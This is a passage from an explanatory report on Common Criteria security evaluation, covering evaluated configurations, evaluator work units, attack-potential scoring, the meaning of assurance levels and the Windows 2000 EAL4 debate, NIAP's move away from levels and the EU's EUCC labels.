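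However, good guidance doesn't keep a product in its certified state. An administrator may enable an older encryption method for one old computer, or change a setting to investigate a fault and forget to change it back. Patel calls this drift. No warning appears when it happens, and usually no one is responsible for checking for it.

Patel's account draws on the work of one evaluator at one American laboratory between 2019 and 2021. Patel could not name the products because of confidentiality. The account shows that evaluators meet these problems, but not how often each one occurs or what share of certified products have them.

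### The case for narrow claims

A security claim must state the conditions under which it holds before anyone can test it. A laboratory can check whether a gateway installed according to its guidance refuses a wrong password, but not whether the gateway is secure in any building and with any administrator. That broader claim would be false for almost every product, because an administrator who wants to sabotage a device usually can.

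An evaluation can also stall when there isn't enough evidence for broad claims, which leaves buyers with no independent examination. A certificate for part of a product is more useful, if buyers know which part it covers.

A careful buyer can also learn from the published conditions what remains to be done. In an example from Common Criteria, a security target requires that administrators not behave maliciously, and the owner can write penalties into their contracts to help meet that condition. In its report on version 22.2 of Ivanti's gateway, NIAP tells prospective users to carefully read the assumptions, the clarification of scope and its reviewers' comments.

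The Orange Book system distinguished evaluation, which the government performed on a product, from certification, which applied to a particular installation, including its hardware and surroundings. Microsoft stated in its support article that no operating system was ever C2 certified and that each site had to obtain its own certification. A narrow evaluation is reasonable under this division because someone else is supposed to check the installation.

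This defence is weak because buyers often do not check that their own installation matches the evaluated configuration and its assumptions. DISA's chief information officer approved the Windows NT installations even though a review commissioned by her own agency had found the floppy disk problem. She told the reporter that she was not aware of the review's conclusions. She took the product's evaluation as approval for its use. According to Route Fifty, she said that DISA looked to the National Security Agency for authority, and "they have just certified Windows NT as a C2 system".

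DISA was a defence agency with access to specialists, and most buyers have fewer resources. Patel believes buyers rarely check what a boundary leaves out, though this is an evaluator's judgement, not a survey result. In the interview with Zorz, Bakhtina pointed out that even a buyer who reads the security target can't learn from it whether the certificate is still active or how the product compares with others on a shortlist; that information is in other documents.

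This objection is strong. It shows that publishing the conditions in a long document is not enough, and that owners need an easier way to find out whether they meet them. But it does not show that vendors should make claims without conditions, which a laboratory still couldn't test.

### Checking the configuration in use

Patel proposes that every certified device have a command that reports whether the device is in its evaluated configuration. When an administrator entered the command, the device would compare its software version and settings with the certified ones. Administrators who had never seen the supplement would learn that a certified state exists. They would also notice when a restart or a forgotten troubleshooting setting had taken the device out of that state, and a buyer could repeat the check years after the purchase.

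The idea has precedents. Cryptographic modules, which carry out encryption, have for years indicated whether they are running in an approved mode. According to Patel, some vendors already supply tools that check whether a product is in its certified configuration. Windows NT had a related tool in the 1990s called C2 Config, which Kelley and Mayson recommended. It came in Microsoft's resource kit and helped administrators set up a C2 system.

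A command of this kind could check only what the device can detect. It might find an unapproved program or a weak encryption setting, but not an unlocked door or a dishonest administrator. An attacker who controlled the device could make it give a false answer. The command would also report a problem whenever an owner installed a security fix, unless the vendor had stated which updates preserve the evaluated configuration, as Patel recommends.

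Patel also suggests publishing the evaluated configuration as a machine-readable file instead of as prose in a supplement. A company could then load the file into its management software and check hundreds of devices against it every night. It would not have to wait for each vendor to build a command or rely entirely on a device's report about itself.

A similar file already exists for the gateway discussed above. DISA's *Ivanti Connect Secure NDM Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2024) explains how to secure the product and is written in a machine-readable format. It doesn't describe the evaluated configuration, but it suggests that the format wouldn't be very difficult. Patel expects that getting purchasing departments to use the additional information would be harder. Automatic comparison would at least be less work for them than reading a supplement for every product.

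Neither remedy would widen the evaluation. If the guidance allowed administrators to leave an excluded function switched on, a gateway could correctly report that it was in its certified state while carrying traffic through a tunnel the laboratory had never examined. Software could detect this and warn the owner only if the published file also listed the functions outside the boundary.

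## How evaluators check the claims

Evaluators check a security target and its product by following the Common Evaluation Methodology (CEM), which sets out the minimum they must do. The 2022 version, the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation*, is 471 pages long.

### Work units and verdicts

The methodology follows the catalogue of assurance requirements, which, like the functional catalogue, is divided into classes, families and components. The classes include tests (ATE) and vulnerability assessment (AVA). Each component includes one or more evaluator actions, which the methodology divides into work units. For example, ASE_OBJ.2-3 is the third work unit for component ASE_OBJ.2, which concerns the objectives in a security target.

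In this work unit, the evaluator must "check that the security objectives rationale traces" every objective for the environment to at least one threat, policy or assumption. This is the corrected wording from the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025). For the gateway, the evaluator takes OE.ROOM, the objective that the owner keeps the gateway in a locked room, and finds that the rationale traces it to the assumption A.ROOM. The evaluator repeats this for any other objective for the environment, and the security target would fail if one did not trace to any threat, policy or assumption.

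Here, "check" means to reach a verdict by a simple comparison that requires no expertise, while "examine" means to reach one by analysis that uses the evaluator's expertise. In the gateway's tracing table, an evaluator can find an empty cell by checking, but has to examine the justification to notice that approved encryption is missing.

Some checks require very little. Whoever writes an add-on module for protection profiles must explain why they chose its assurance requirements. The errata include a reminder to evaluators that any explanation is correct if it is coherent and not obviously inconsistent with the rest of the module or the profiles the module extends.

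Evaluators give verdicts on evaluator actions, not on individual work units. Each verdict is inconclusive until the evaluator changes it to pass or fail. An action passes only if the evaluator has completed all its work units, found the requirement met, fully understood the evidence and noticed no obvious contradictions in it. Evaluators don't have to compare every document with every other one to look for contradictions.

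If a single work unit is unmet, its action fails, and so do the component, the class and the whole evaluation. Evaluators don't average their results, so excellent encryption can't compensate for a missing instruction in the manual.

A problem found during evaluation usually leads to a correction. An evaluator who gives a fail verdict must write an observation report that describes the problem, its severity, who should resolve it and by when. The vendor can then correct the document or product and resubmit it. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, has described the usual evaluation as a "ping-pong run" in which evaluators examine several assurance classes separately. Buyers can't tell from a pass how many attempts the product needed.

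### Patel's study of failed evaluations

The methodology describes what evaluators should do, but not what tends to go wrong. Patel sorted evaluation failures into nine classes, from badly drawn boundaries to changes after certification, and found no earlier study that catalogued such failures from the evaluator's side. To be included, a failure had to recur across vendors and product types, correspond to identifiable work units, and be something a product team could have prevented.

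Patel drew on the standard, on published security targets and certification reports, on the research literature, and on personal experience at one American laboratory. That experience was mainly in testing cryptography, collecting evidence and verifying guidance, so the paper is strongest on those subjects. Vulnerability analysis was the furthest from Patel's own work. The study is qualitative and gives no frequencies.

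### Documents and development

The evaluators begin with the security target. If it claims exact conformance to a protection profile, they compare the two requirement by requirement. Sometimes they find that the product can't do what the profile requires. In Patel's examples, a profile requires a device to store audit records locally but the device has no storage for them, or a vendor selects an algorithm that the firmware doesn't include. Since rewriting the document can't add a missing feature, the vendor has to change the product, renegotiate the claims or abandon the evaluation. In one public case about audit storage, however, the American scheme settled the matter with a ruling.

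Evaluators next examine the design documents. The most basic is the functional specification, which describes the interfaces through which people and other systems reach the product's security functions. Higher assurance levels add descriptions of the architecture, subsystems and modules, and eventually source code. For the gateway, an evaluator would check whether the specification describes a login at every interface that accepts an administrator's commands. With a more detailed design, the evaluator could identify the module that checks the password. The most demanding evaluations include a mathematical model of the security functions, and the evaluator must rerun the vendor's formal proof and confirm that the result is identical.

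Patel reports that vendors often assemble functional specifications from datasheets. Such a document describes the product's purpose but not how its interfaces respond to a wrong password or a malformed message. The laboratory returns it, and the vendor revises it until the evaluators can use it.

Evaluators test the installation instructions by following them. They also look for guidance that is incomplete or unreasonable. To find omissions, an evaluator can map the guidance to the functional specification and check whether any function lacks instructions. Guidance is unreasonable if it contradicts the security target or places an excessive burden on the user. For example, an instruction to inspect the gateway for tampering every hour might be unreasonable even if it would improve security.

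The life-cycle requirements concern how the vendor develops, labels and delivers the product. Evaluators may review who can enter the development site, who can change files on the development systems, and how the vendor handles reported flaws. They also need to know that the copy in the laboratory is the version named on the certificate. According to Patel, some vendors supply a version number but can't connect it to the firmware image they delivered for testing. If the vendor changes the firmware during the evaluation, weeks of test results may become useless.

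### Functional tests

In evaluations based on assurance levels, the vendor usually writes and runs tests. The evaluators check how well these cover the interfaces in the functional specification, and they also run their own tests. Because the vendor writes both the specification and its tests, an interface missing from the specification may also be missing from the tests. The evaluators then have to notice the gap while studying the design or using the product.

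The American scheme and the international groups that write collaborative profiles publish test activities for each functional requirement. These specify the setup, the steps to try and the expected result. According to atsec (2024), people writing such activities under Part 4 of CC:2022 can derive them from the methodology's work units, starting from either an assurance requirement or a functional requirement. If a security target requires these activities, evaluators must use them to reach their verdicts.

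Since the instructions are public, a vendor can run the same tests before paying a laboratory to run them. Patel considers this the most direct way to avoid false claims, and gives an example of one involving TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. When two machines open a TLS connection, they agree on a cipher suite, a named combination of cryptographic algorithms. Suppose the security target lists twelve suites, but when the evaluator offers them to the device one at a time and records the network traffic, the device accepts only nine. Patel gives this as a typical pattern and doesn't attribute it to a named product.

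Vendors rarely make such claims on purpose. Some copy the security target from an older product, and others write it from a specification sheet instead of the product version they send to the laboratory. Sometimes the product supports the missing suites, but following the instructions for the evaluated configuration turns them off.

Testing of the affected requirement stops while the vendor decides how to respond. The vendor can add the three cipher suites to the firmware or, if the profile permits it, remove them from the security target. If the vendor removes them, the device passes unchanged because the claim now matches what it does. This is a legitimate correction, and supporting fewer cipher suites doesn't make a device less secure. It would be more serious if the security target claimed that the device rejected an outdated version of TLS and the test showed that it accepted one. Removing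 that claim would make the document accurate but leave the weakness in place.

### Why a correct refusal is hard to prove

Many security requirements concern things a product must not do, so evaluators spend much of their time testing whether it refuses to do them. A successful connection is easy to document because the recorded traffic shows it was completed, but a refusal on an encrypted connection leaves much weaker evidence.

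Suppose an evaluator tries to log in to the gateway with a wrong password over SSH, a protocol for encrypted remote administration. The recording shows an encrypted exchange, and then the connection closes. The encryption hides why it closed, and the evaluator's screen doesn't show the password. The recording might look much the same if the gateway had closed the connection because of an unrelated fault.

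A refusal counts only if the device refused for the right reason. A device that rejects a broken chain of digital certificates because of some other error might accept the next broken chain that doesn't trigger that error. To support the verdict, evaluators keep screenshots and detailed notes of what they typed, and they can repeat the login with the correct password. But the scheme's reviewers still depend partly on the evaluator's account. Patel proposes that devices log a reason for every refusal, which would also help administrators find out why a login failed.

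### What the tests miss

A product can pass every prescribed test although some of its functions received much less testing than others. Patel gives three reasons for this.

When the gateway receives a connection, the evaluator controls the other machine and can vary each part of the exchange. Connections that the gateway opens itself, for example to send its logs to a server, are harder to test because the evaluator can try only what the gateway's own commands permit. Patel sometimes had to copy testing tools onto the device and run them there.

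Other requirements apply only when part of a product fails. For example, a device may have to stop working if its source of random numbers fails, but an evaluator often can't cause that failure from outside. The vendor may then supply a version that can simulate the failure, so the evaluator tests something slightly different from the product that customers buy.

The tests also cover requirements separately. One might check whether the gateway rejects a revoked digital certificate, and another whether it can resume an interrupted session. Neither would show whether a client could resume a session after its certificate had been revoked.

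A laboratory can follow its instructions and still leave these gaps, because the instructions have to work for every product of a given type and testing all combinations of features would be impossible. But the certificate shows the same result for a function with dozens of tests as for one that the evaluator could barely reach.

### Cryptography

The cryptography requirements are the most exact in a profile, specifying algorithms, modes and key sizes. Yet vendors often get the algorithms from another company's library and the random numbers from another company's chip, so they may understand this part of their product least.

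The American scheme requires a separate validation certificate for each claimed algorithm if the US standards institute NIST has a validation programme for it. A vendor's certificate may cover the right library but a different key size or processor, or a version from before the latest security patch. The laboratory's own tests can't replace the certificate, so the vendor has to obtain the right one.

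Random number generation is hard to evaluate for practical reasons. A key is only as hard to guess as the random numbers used to generate it, so evaluators need an estimate of how unpredictable the device's physical source of randomness is. This requires a long, unbroken series of raw output, often more than a small device can store. Patel describes scripts that compressed the output and moved it to laboratory storage in pieces. Some products have no supported way to export the raw output, and the chip's manufacturer may refuse to document the source.

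Vendors must also show that the device destroys keys it no longer needs. Flash memory spreads data across cells to reduce wear, so when the device overwrites a key, the new data may go to another cell and leave the old key intact. The vendor must then show that no copy remains, although the hardware's designers did not plan for this requirement.

### The search for vulnerabilities

Functional tests show whether a product does what its requirements state. In vulnerability analysis, evaluators look for ways to make the product violate those requirements. They identify possible weaknesses, estimate whether an attacker with the assumed ability could exploit them, and try the promising attacks on the product. An attempted attack may suggest another weakness, so evaluators may repeat these steps several times.

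The component AVA_VAN.1 requires a search of public sources. From AVA_VAN.2 upwards, evaluators also analyse the vendor's documents, and this analysis becomes more systematic at AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5. The methodology suggests five kinds of attack to consider:

- bypassing a protection, for instance by using a forgotten support interface
- tampering with the product, for instance by filling its audit log or altering its memory
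- attacking a mechanism directly, for instance by guessing passwords
- monitoring the product, for instance by measuring its power consumption
- misuse, including mistakes that result from poor guidance

In one of its examples of bypassing, a user starts a background process that sends highly sensitive data to the user's terminal, then logs out and logs back in at a lower level of sensitivity. If the process is still running, the user receives data they should no longer receive.

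Evaluators can use a list of this kind as a reminder of where to look, but it doesn't show what they will find. When they test the twelve cipher suites, they know every item to test and when the work is finished, but nobody knows how many unknown flaws there are. As Patel puts it, "there is no work unit for finding an unknown flaw". If the evaluators find none, the product may be sound, or they may not have thought of the right attack.

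At AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5, evaluators must decide in advance which evidence they will study and how they will form hypotheses about weaknesses. They might plan to consider malformed input at every external interface. This makes the search orderly and lets a reviewer see what it covered. But the evaluators still have to think of the hypotheses, so the result depends on their skill, their curiosity and the time available. According to Patel, an attacker needed only a paperclip and a small hole in the case to defeat one certified PIN-entry device, an attack nobody had thought to consider.

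Most evaluations based on American profiles are much less demanding. Evaluators search for publicly known vulnerabilities, then try to exploit any that seem relevant, assuming an attacker with the lowest rated level of ability. They can still miss known problems. If the gateway contains an outdated software library that the vendor hasn't disclosed, they won't know to look up its flaws. Patel therefore recommends giving the laboratory a complete list of components.

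Evaluators check whether the product implements its cryptographic algorithms correctly, but they do not look for weaknesses in the algorithms themselves.

### Scoring an attack

A product can pass even if the evaluators find a working attack, as long as the attack takes more effort than the product is required to withstand. Evaluators measure this effort, called attack potential, by adding points for five factors, as set out in Annex B of the methodology.

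| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the weakness and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a fortnight 2, a month 4, then 3 more for each extra month up to four months (13) and 2 more for each up to six months (17); longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
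| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke types 9 |

Restricted knowledge is information that the developer shares under a confidentiality agreement. Sensitive knowledge stays within particular teams, and only a few individuals have critical knowledge. The window of opportunity reflects how long the attacker needs access to the product, how many copies of it the attack requires and whether someone might notice the attack. If the attacker can't get enough access, the evaluators treat the weakness as unexploitable and don't need to score it.

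The total places the attack in one of five bands.

| Total | Attack potential required | Components the product can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.1 to 5 |

Suppose the evaluators discover that a malformed message lets an attacker give the gateway commands without logging in. They estimate that an expert would need 20 days to find the flaw and develop the attack, which gives 6 points for expertise and 4 for time. The attacker needs only public manuals, an ordinary laptop and a gateway that anyone can reach over the internet, so the other factors add no points. The total is 10, which is Enhanced-Basic. The gateway passes this part of the evaluation if its security target claims AVA_VAN.2, but fails if the target claims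 AVA_VAN.3.

If the expert needed only 12 days, the points for time would fall from 4 to 2, and the total from 10 to 8. The attack would then be rated Basic, and the gateway would fail every vulnerability component. If the attack took 20 days but also required design documents that only one of the vendor's teams could see, it would gain 7 points for sensitive knowledge, bringing the total to 17, and the gateway would pass AVA_VAN.3 as well.

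An attack that scores above the level the product must resist doesn't fail the product, but counts as a residual vulnerability. Guidance from FMV, the Swedish Defence Materiel Administration, requires evaluators to report only the residual vulnerabilities in the next band up. At AVA_VAN.2, they would have to report the 10-point attack on the gateway but not the 17-point one. FMV reasons that evaluators typically won't recognise vulnerabilities that require very high attack potential.

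The score can also become outdated. If someone publishes a tool that automates the 10-point attack, a layman might succeed within a day, and the total would fall to 0. Capable AI tools could have a similar effect by reducing the time and expertise an attacker needs.

The annex acknowledges that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies. Its own example also contains mistakes. Users in the example choose a code of at least four digits, with no digit repeated and no simple sequences such as 7654. That leaves 5,026 four-digit codes, and an attacker who can try 60 an hour will need about 42 hours on average. The annex gives this attack a total of 1 point and describes it as below Basic. But according to its own table, an attack that takes several days scores 1 for time and 1 for easy access, for a total of 2. Basic also starts at 0, so no attack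 can fall below it. The mistakes don't affect the verdict, because the product fails with either score.

Smart cards have their own scoring rules, partly because attackers can buy a card and take it apart in a laboratory. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025) interprets the methodology for these products, drawing on the experience of evaluators and the industry. According to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards organisation, the smart card method uses different tables and point values and rates identifying an attack as a separate phase. Scores for smart cards and gateways are therefore not directly comparable.

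### Whether two laboratories would agree

The methodology treats repeatable and reproducible results as a basic principle and makes each scheme responsible for keeping reports consistent across evaluations. The smart card industry has gone further. Merle, in *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards*, lists comparable evaluation results among the aims of a working group of vendors, laboratories and certification bodies. ENISA's *Minimum ITSEF Requirements for Security Evaluations of Smart Cards and Similar Devices* (2023) specifies the skills and equipment a laboratory needs to carry out the known types of attack.

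These measures should make results more consistent, but nobody appears to have published a study of how often two laboratories reach the same verdict on the same product. Given how the work is structured, two evaluators would probably find the same empty cell in a tracing table, and both would probably count nine cipher suites if they followed the same instructions on the same version.

Evaluators are less likely to agree in vulnerability analysis. The methodology describes their approach as "not reproducible" when they recognise a weakness from experience, although they must document what they find. Even two laboratories that found the same flaw could score it differently. In the gateway example, whether the product passed at AVA_VAN.2 would depend on whether evaluators thought an expert needed 12 days or 20. The annex lets evaluators choose intermediate values when a factor is close to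 a boundary, which reduces the effect of small differences in judgement on the score but gives evaluators more discretion.

A scheme could measure how much results vary between laboratories by giving several of them identical copies of a product with planted flaws, then comparing how many flaws each laboratory found and how many points it assigned to each attack. The test would be expensive because every laboratory would have to do a large part of an evaluation, but the scheme could limit it to vulnerability analysis, where results are likely to differ most.

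## What evaluation assurance levels measure and how they are misread

The assurance requirements in the security target determine how much checking evaluators do. The table lists the seven evaluation assurance levels from Part 5 of Common Criteria and what each level mainly adds to the one below it.

| Level | Official name | What it adds | Vulnerability analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | A short security target, a review of the guidance, independent tests | AVA_VAN.1 |
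| EAL2 | Structurally tested | A full security target, a basic design, the vendor's own tests, secure delivery | AVA_VAN.2 |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | More complete tests, security controls at the development site | AVA_VAN.2 |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | A complete description of the interfaces, a modular design, source code | AVA_VAN.3 |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Design documents in a notation with fixed rules, well-structured code | AVA_VAN.4 |
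| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A mathematical model of selected security policies, a simple and layered design | AVA_VAN.5 |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | A mathematical description of the high-level design, independent confirmation of all the vendor's test results | AVA_VAN.5 |

The steps between levels are uneven. At EAL1 the vendor may list the functional requirements without deriving them from threats, so the security target contains no argument that they are sufficient. EAL3 requires more testing than EAL2 but no harder search for vulnerabilities. The gateway with the 10-point attack would pass the vulnerability analysis at both of those levels and fail it at EAL4.

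EAL4 is probably the highest level a vendor can afford to reach with an existing product. To reach EAL5 or above, the vendor usually has to plan for it from the start. EAL7 is practical only for products with a narrow security function that can be analysed mathematically. In lecture slides, Clifton (2019) counted seven products at EAL7 among more than 2,000 registered products. His examples included an optical switch and a data diode, which lets data flow in only one direction. Windows and Red Hat Linux were at EAL4.

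### What "EAL4+" means

Vendors can augment a level by adding an assurance component from a family that the level leaves out, or by replacing a component with a higher one from the same family. They have to justify the addition, and they can't remove anything, so "EAL4 minus source code" is not a valid claim.

People usually write an augmented level with a plus sign, which doesn't show what the vendor added. Many vendors add a component from ALC_FLR, the family that covers how they handle reported flaws, because none of the seven levels includes one. Others add a much harder vulnerability analysis, and EAL4 with either addition is written "EAL4+".

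Products evaluated at EAL4 can differ widely in the attackers they must resist. Windows 2000 received EAL4 augmented with ALC_FLR.3, and its evaluators had to show resistance only to attackers with what the edition of the criteria then in use called low attack potential. The Security IC Protection Profile requires smart card chips to reach at least EAL4 augmented with AVA_VAN.5 and with stricter security at the development site. These chips must resist attackers with high attack potential who can take them apart in a laboratory.

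The security claims for the two products also differ. The chip has to protect its secrets from someone who physically holds it, whereas the claims for Windows 2000 could assume a building that keeps intruders out. A third product with the same EAL4+ label differs from both. *Mind the Gap*, by Beckert, Bruns and Grebing, describes a Java Card system, which runs small programs on smart cards. Its developers applied every formal method that EAL7 requires.

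The assurance level therefore can't rank these products. The functional requirements state what the vendor claims the product does, and the level indicates how closely evaluators examined that claim. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Shapiro imagines a customer who needs software that paints the screen black. A vendor could obtain EAL4 for software that very reliably paints it red. A higher level is better only when two products meet the same requirements and those requirements suit the buyer. Whether products at higher levels have fewer vulnerabilities is a separate, statistical question.

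One product can be certified at two levels. The Australian scheme certified Windows Vista and Windows Server 2008 at EAL1 while an American evaluation for EAL4+ was still under way, as Microsoft confirmed to customers. Both products later received EAL4+. A customer already running Vista could have more confidence in its security claims after the second certificate, but the certificate added no protection to the computer.

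### The Windows 2000 certificate

On 29 October 2002, Microsoft (2002) announced that Windows 2000 had reached EAL4 after a "multiyear, multimillion-dollar commitment". The press release quoted an analyst at the research firm Gartner who thought certification at such high levels should be a top criterion for all software purchases. The release gave the level and the augmentation but did not name the protection profile.

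The profile was the NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), derived from the Orange Book's C2 class. It was meant for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection against "inadvertent or casual attempts to breach the system security". The NSA said the profile was not for organisations facing determined, well-funded attackers and did not fully address malicious developers or administrators.

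The profile lists no threats. It derives every objective from three policies: only authorised people may use the system, they may see only what they need to know, and they are accountable for what they do. It also assumes that every other system the computer communicates with is under the same management and security policy. That assumption is false once the computer is connected to the internet.

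Shapiro, an operating systems researcher at Johns Hopkins University, published his essay in response to the announcement. He first criticized the profile's requirements, which he paraphrased as an instruction to customers not to connect Windows to the internet, run e-mail, or install software from anyone they did not trust completely. He accepted that this was the most complete operating system profile available, so Microsoft might have had no better option, and that commercial Unix systems met no stronger requirements.

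Shapiro's second criticism was that an EAL4 evaluation is like an audit in which the accountant checks that all the paperwork is there but never checks the numbers. He wrote that evaluators inspected essentially none of the code. He concluded that Microsoft had spent millions of dollars to give customers strong confidence that Windows met an inadequate set of requirements. Shapiro was developing a rival operating system, EROS, and expected it to reach EAL7 eventually.

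A few days after the announcement, Shapiro (2002) took a milder view of the level in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, a message to a cryptography mailing list. He called the difference between EAL3 and EAL4 significant, because EAL4 requires the vendor to have a design and the evaluators to examine the design documents. But he also accused the Common Criteria community of "grade inflation". The profile describes its setting as one of "moderate" risk, which he advised people to read as "low". He thought the community exaggerated the lower levels because it feared that vendors would think assurance impossibly difficult.

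Jarvis (2004) gave the most detailed reply in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*. He quoted the methodology to show that evaluators at EAL4 do read some of the source code. They choose the sample themselves, are meant to include complex parts, and continue sampling if the first part raises concerns. They also visit the development site and run their own tests. Jarvis agreed that the profile's requirements were not enough for a computer on the internet, but answered that nobody had claimed they were. He argued that buyers should read the security target, and that it was not a flaw in the standard if they compared products by level alone.

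NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) supports Jarvis's account of the testing. The laboratory installed five configurations, ran Microsoft's entire automated test suite on each, and wrote further tests where it thought Microsoft's were missing or inadequate. The profile assumes that users cooperate, but NIAP's reviewers expected that some might try to get around the security controls.

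Another defence was that the certificate's claim was modest. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) called Windows 2000 "securable" rather than secure, because the certificate showed only that an administrator could configure it to meet the requirements. Microsoft's security target went beyond the profile, but the evaluation left out e-mail services, web applications, firewall functions and Terminal Services, which let people use a Windows computer remotely.

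Jarvis is right about the source code, so Shapiro's comparison with an audit that ignores the numbers is unfair. But Shapiro's first criticism still holds, and it matters more. Even if the evaluators had read every line of code, they would only have become more certain that Windows met a profile unsuitable for the internet.

Jarvis's defence also puts too much of the blame on buyers, because the vendor encouraged the misreading. When Windows Server 2003 and Windows XP reached EAL4, a post on Microsoft's website, *Windows Server 2003 and XP SP2 have achieved Common Criteria EAL4*, presented the result as "a measure of how secure" the products were. A single number from 1 to 7 is easy to advertise this way, and anyone who proposes levels for AI developers will face the same problem.

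### Formal proofs that stop before the code

"Formally verified" at EAL7 suggests that somebody has proved the product correct. What the vendor proves is a set of statements about the design.

The vendor begins with a formal security policy model, a mathematical definition of what it means for the product to be secure. At EAL7 the vendor also writes the functional specification and the high-level design partly in mathematical form and proves that they correspond. Module descriptions can remain semi-formal, such as diagrams with text. The standard does not require a proof that the program code does what the design describes, so evaluators rely on testing and on a detailed mapping between design and code.

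Beckert and colleagues show what such a proof could look like, using a smart card that works as an electronic purse. One requirement is that when the event log is full, the card must report the problem and not carry out any further events that belong in the log. The researchers took a version of the card's program that other researchers had annotated with exact specifications and proved to meet them. When the log is full, one method has to stop with an error and leave the card's state unchanged. But to show that the card meets the whole requirement, someone must also prove that every event that belongs in the log passes through this method, because an event that bypassed it would go unrecorded even if the method itself was correct.

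The original purse, Mondex, had passed evaluation at E6, the highest level of the older European criteria, with proofs its developers wrote by hand. Neither those proofs nor the ones for the Java Card system covered the source code.

Proofs about a design can't rule out programming errors, but they are still valuable. They can rule out a design mistake that even perfect programmers would reproduce, such as a rule that lets one user's data reach another.

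In *Your System is Secure?*, Heiser suggests that the standard requires proofs only about the design because proofs about code did not seem feasible. The effort of such proofs grows steeply with program size. Products intended for EAL6 or EAL7 are typically separation kernels, small operating system cores that only keep programs apart, and even these have about 4,000 lines of code. Heiser's own team was then verifying seL4, a more capable kernel of up to 10,000 lines. He argued that once complete verification was possible, the standard should require it, because a certificate at the highest level could otherwise create a false sense of security. Even his team's proof would depend on the correctness of the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions.

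By 2010 the seL4 verification had succeeded, but according to Beckert and colleagues nobody had yet certified the result. They thought evaluators might accept specifications written into the code as design documents, but the decision was up to the individual evaluator. They opposed adding an eighth assurance level for verified code because it might make companies even less willing to use formal verification. At that time only three certified products, all hardware, had reached EAL6 or higher.

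### Why the American scheme gave up levels

NIAP stopped accepting evaluations based on assurance levels in 2013, according to *NIAP Certification vs EAL Certification for Security Testing*, a guide from the equipment vendor Black Box. Products must now conform exactly to a NIAP-approved profile, and each profile lists its own assurance requirements and tests.

In *EAL Certification is Dead*, the vendor Forum Systems blames the narrow boundaries that companies drew around their products. A company could have a small part of a product evaluated at a high level, then advertise that level without mentioning the boundary. According to atsec's *Understanding Policy Letter 12 Core Functionality*, NIAP requires the protection profile to cover a product's core functionality, which it defines as "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed".

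Buyers gained certificates they could compare, and vendors gained published tests they could run in advance, but the evaluations became shallower. At EAL4, evaluators read a modular design and some of the source code, then attack the product as someone with Enhanced-Basic attack potential would. Under most American profiles, they search for publicly known flaws and assume the weakest attacker. A vendor who wants a deeper examination can't get one by augmentation, because Common Criteria does not allow augmentation for security targets that claim exact conformance.

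Some evaluators objected at the time. atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) warned that the people writing the new international profiles seemed to think they could make instructions so specific that a laboratory need only execute them. The article called an evaluation reduced to a checklist "the ultimate victory of form over contents". Powell, who helped run atsec's American laboratory, complained in *The Gift of Guidelines* (2013) that separate groups wrote NIAP's profiles with no common policy on assurance. Laboratories earn money from deep evaluations, so they had a reason to dislike the change, but the design and code reviews they wanted to keep can find flaws that a fixed test misses.

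The change also doesn't remove the main weakness of the Windows 2000 certificate, which was in the government profile that the evaluation already followed.

### Why Europe kept them

Some other national schemes also accept only products that follow an approved profile, according to Keyfactor's *Common Criteria Evaluation*. European schemes, however, continued to certify products by level, probably in part because of the smart card industry. A bank or passport office needs to know whether a chip can resist a skilled attacker with laboratory equipment, and it would learn very little from a search for published flaws. Levels also let vendors have a product evaluated when nobody has written a profile for it.

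The European Union's scheme, EUCC, began issuing certificates in 2025 under two broader labels, "substantial" and "high". The EU's Cybersecurity Act associates "substantial" with attackers of limited skill and resources, and "high" with attackers who have significant skill and resources. Under the EUCC regulation, the label depends on the level of vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN), not on the overall evaluation assurance level. AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 correspond to "substantial", and AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5 to "high".

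EAL1 to EAL3 without augmentation therefore fall under "substantial", and EAL4 to EAL7 under "high". These labels emphasize how strong an attacker the product must resist, which is closer to what most buyers want to know, but they are coarse. An operating system at plain EAL4 and a chip with AVA_VAN.5 would both be "high", although the 17-point attack on the gateway would be acceptable at AVA_VAN.3 and would fail a product at AVA_VAN.5. A buyer choosing between "high" products still needs the number of the vulnerability component and the list of requirements that the evaluators tested.

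## What an evaluation costs in time, money and documents

A higher assurance level costs more because the vendor has to write more documents and the laboratory has to examine them. Published figures tend to cover only what the laboratory charges and how long it takes, not the full cost.

Suppose the gateway's vendor wants a certificate at EAL2. The vendor negotiates a fee with a laboratory, and the scheme may charge for its review. If nobody on staff has written a security target, the vendor probably hires a consultant. Engineers who would otherwise be building the next version spend months describing the current one and answering the evaluators' questions. The vendor can't sell to buyers who insist on a certificate until it gets one. When the next version is ready, the vendor has to pay again, for either a new evaluation or a review of the changes.

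### The GAO study of 2006

The U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied the American scheme between May 2005 and February 2006. *Information Assurance* (2006) draws on GAO's interviews with vendors, laboratories, officials and two industry groups, and on its survey of 24 federal agencies. All 24 replied, but GAO did not verify their answers. The vendors differed in size, but GAO chose them partly because they had well-known brands and led their markets, so the study can't show how many companies avoided evaluation because of the price.

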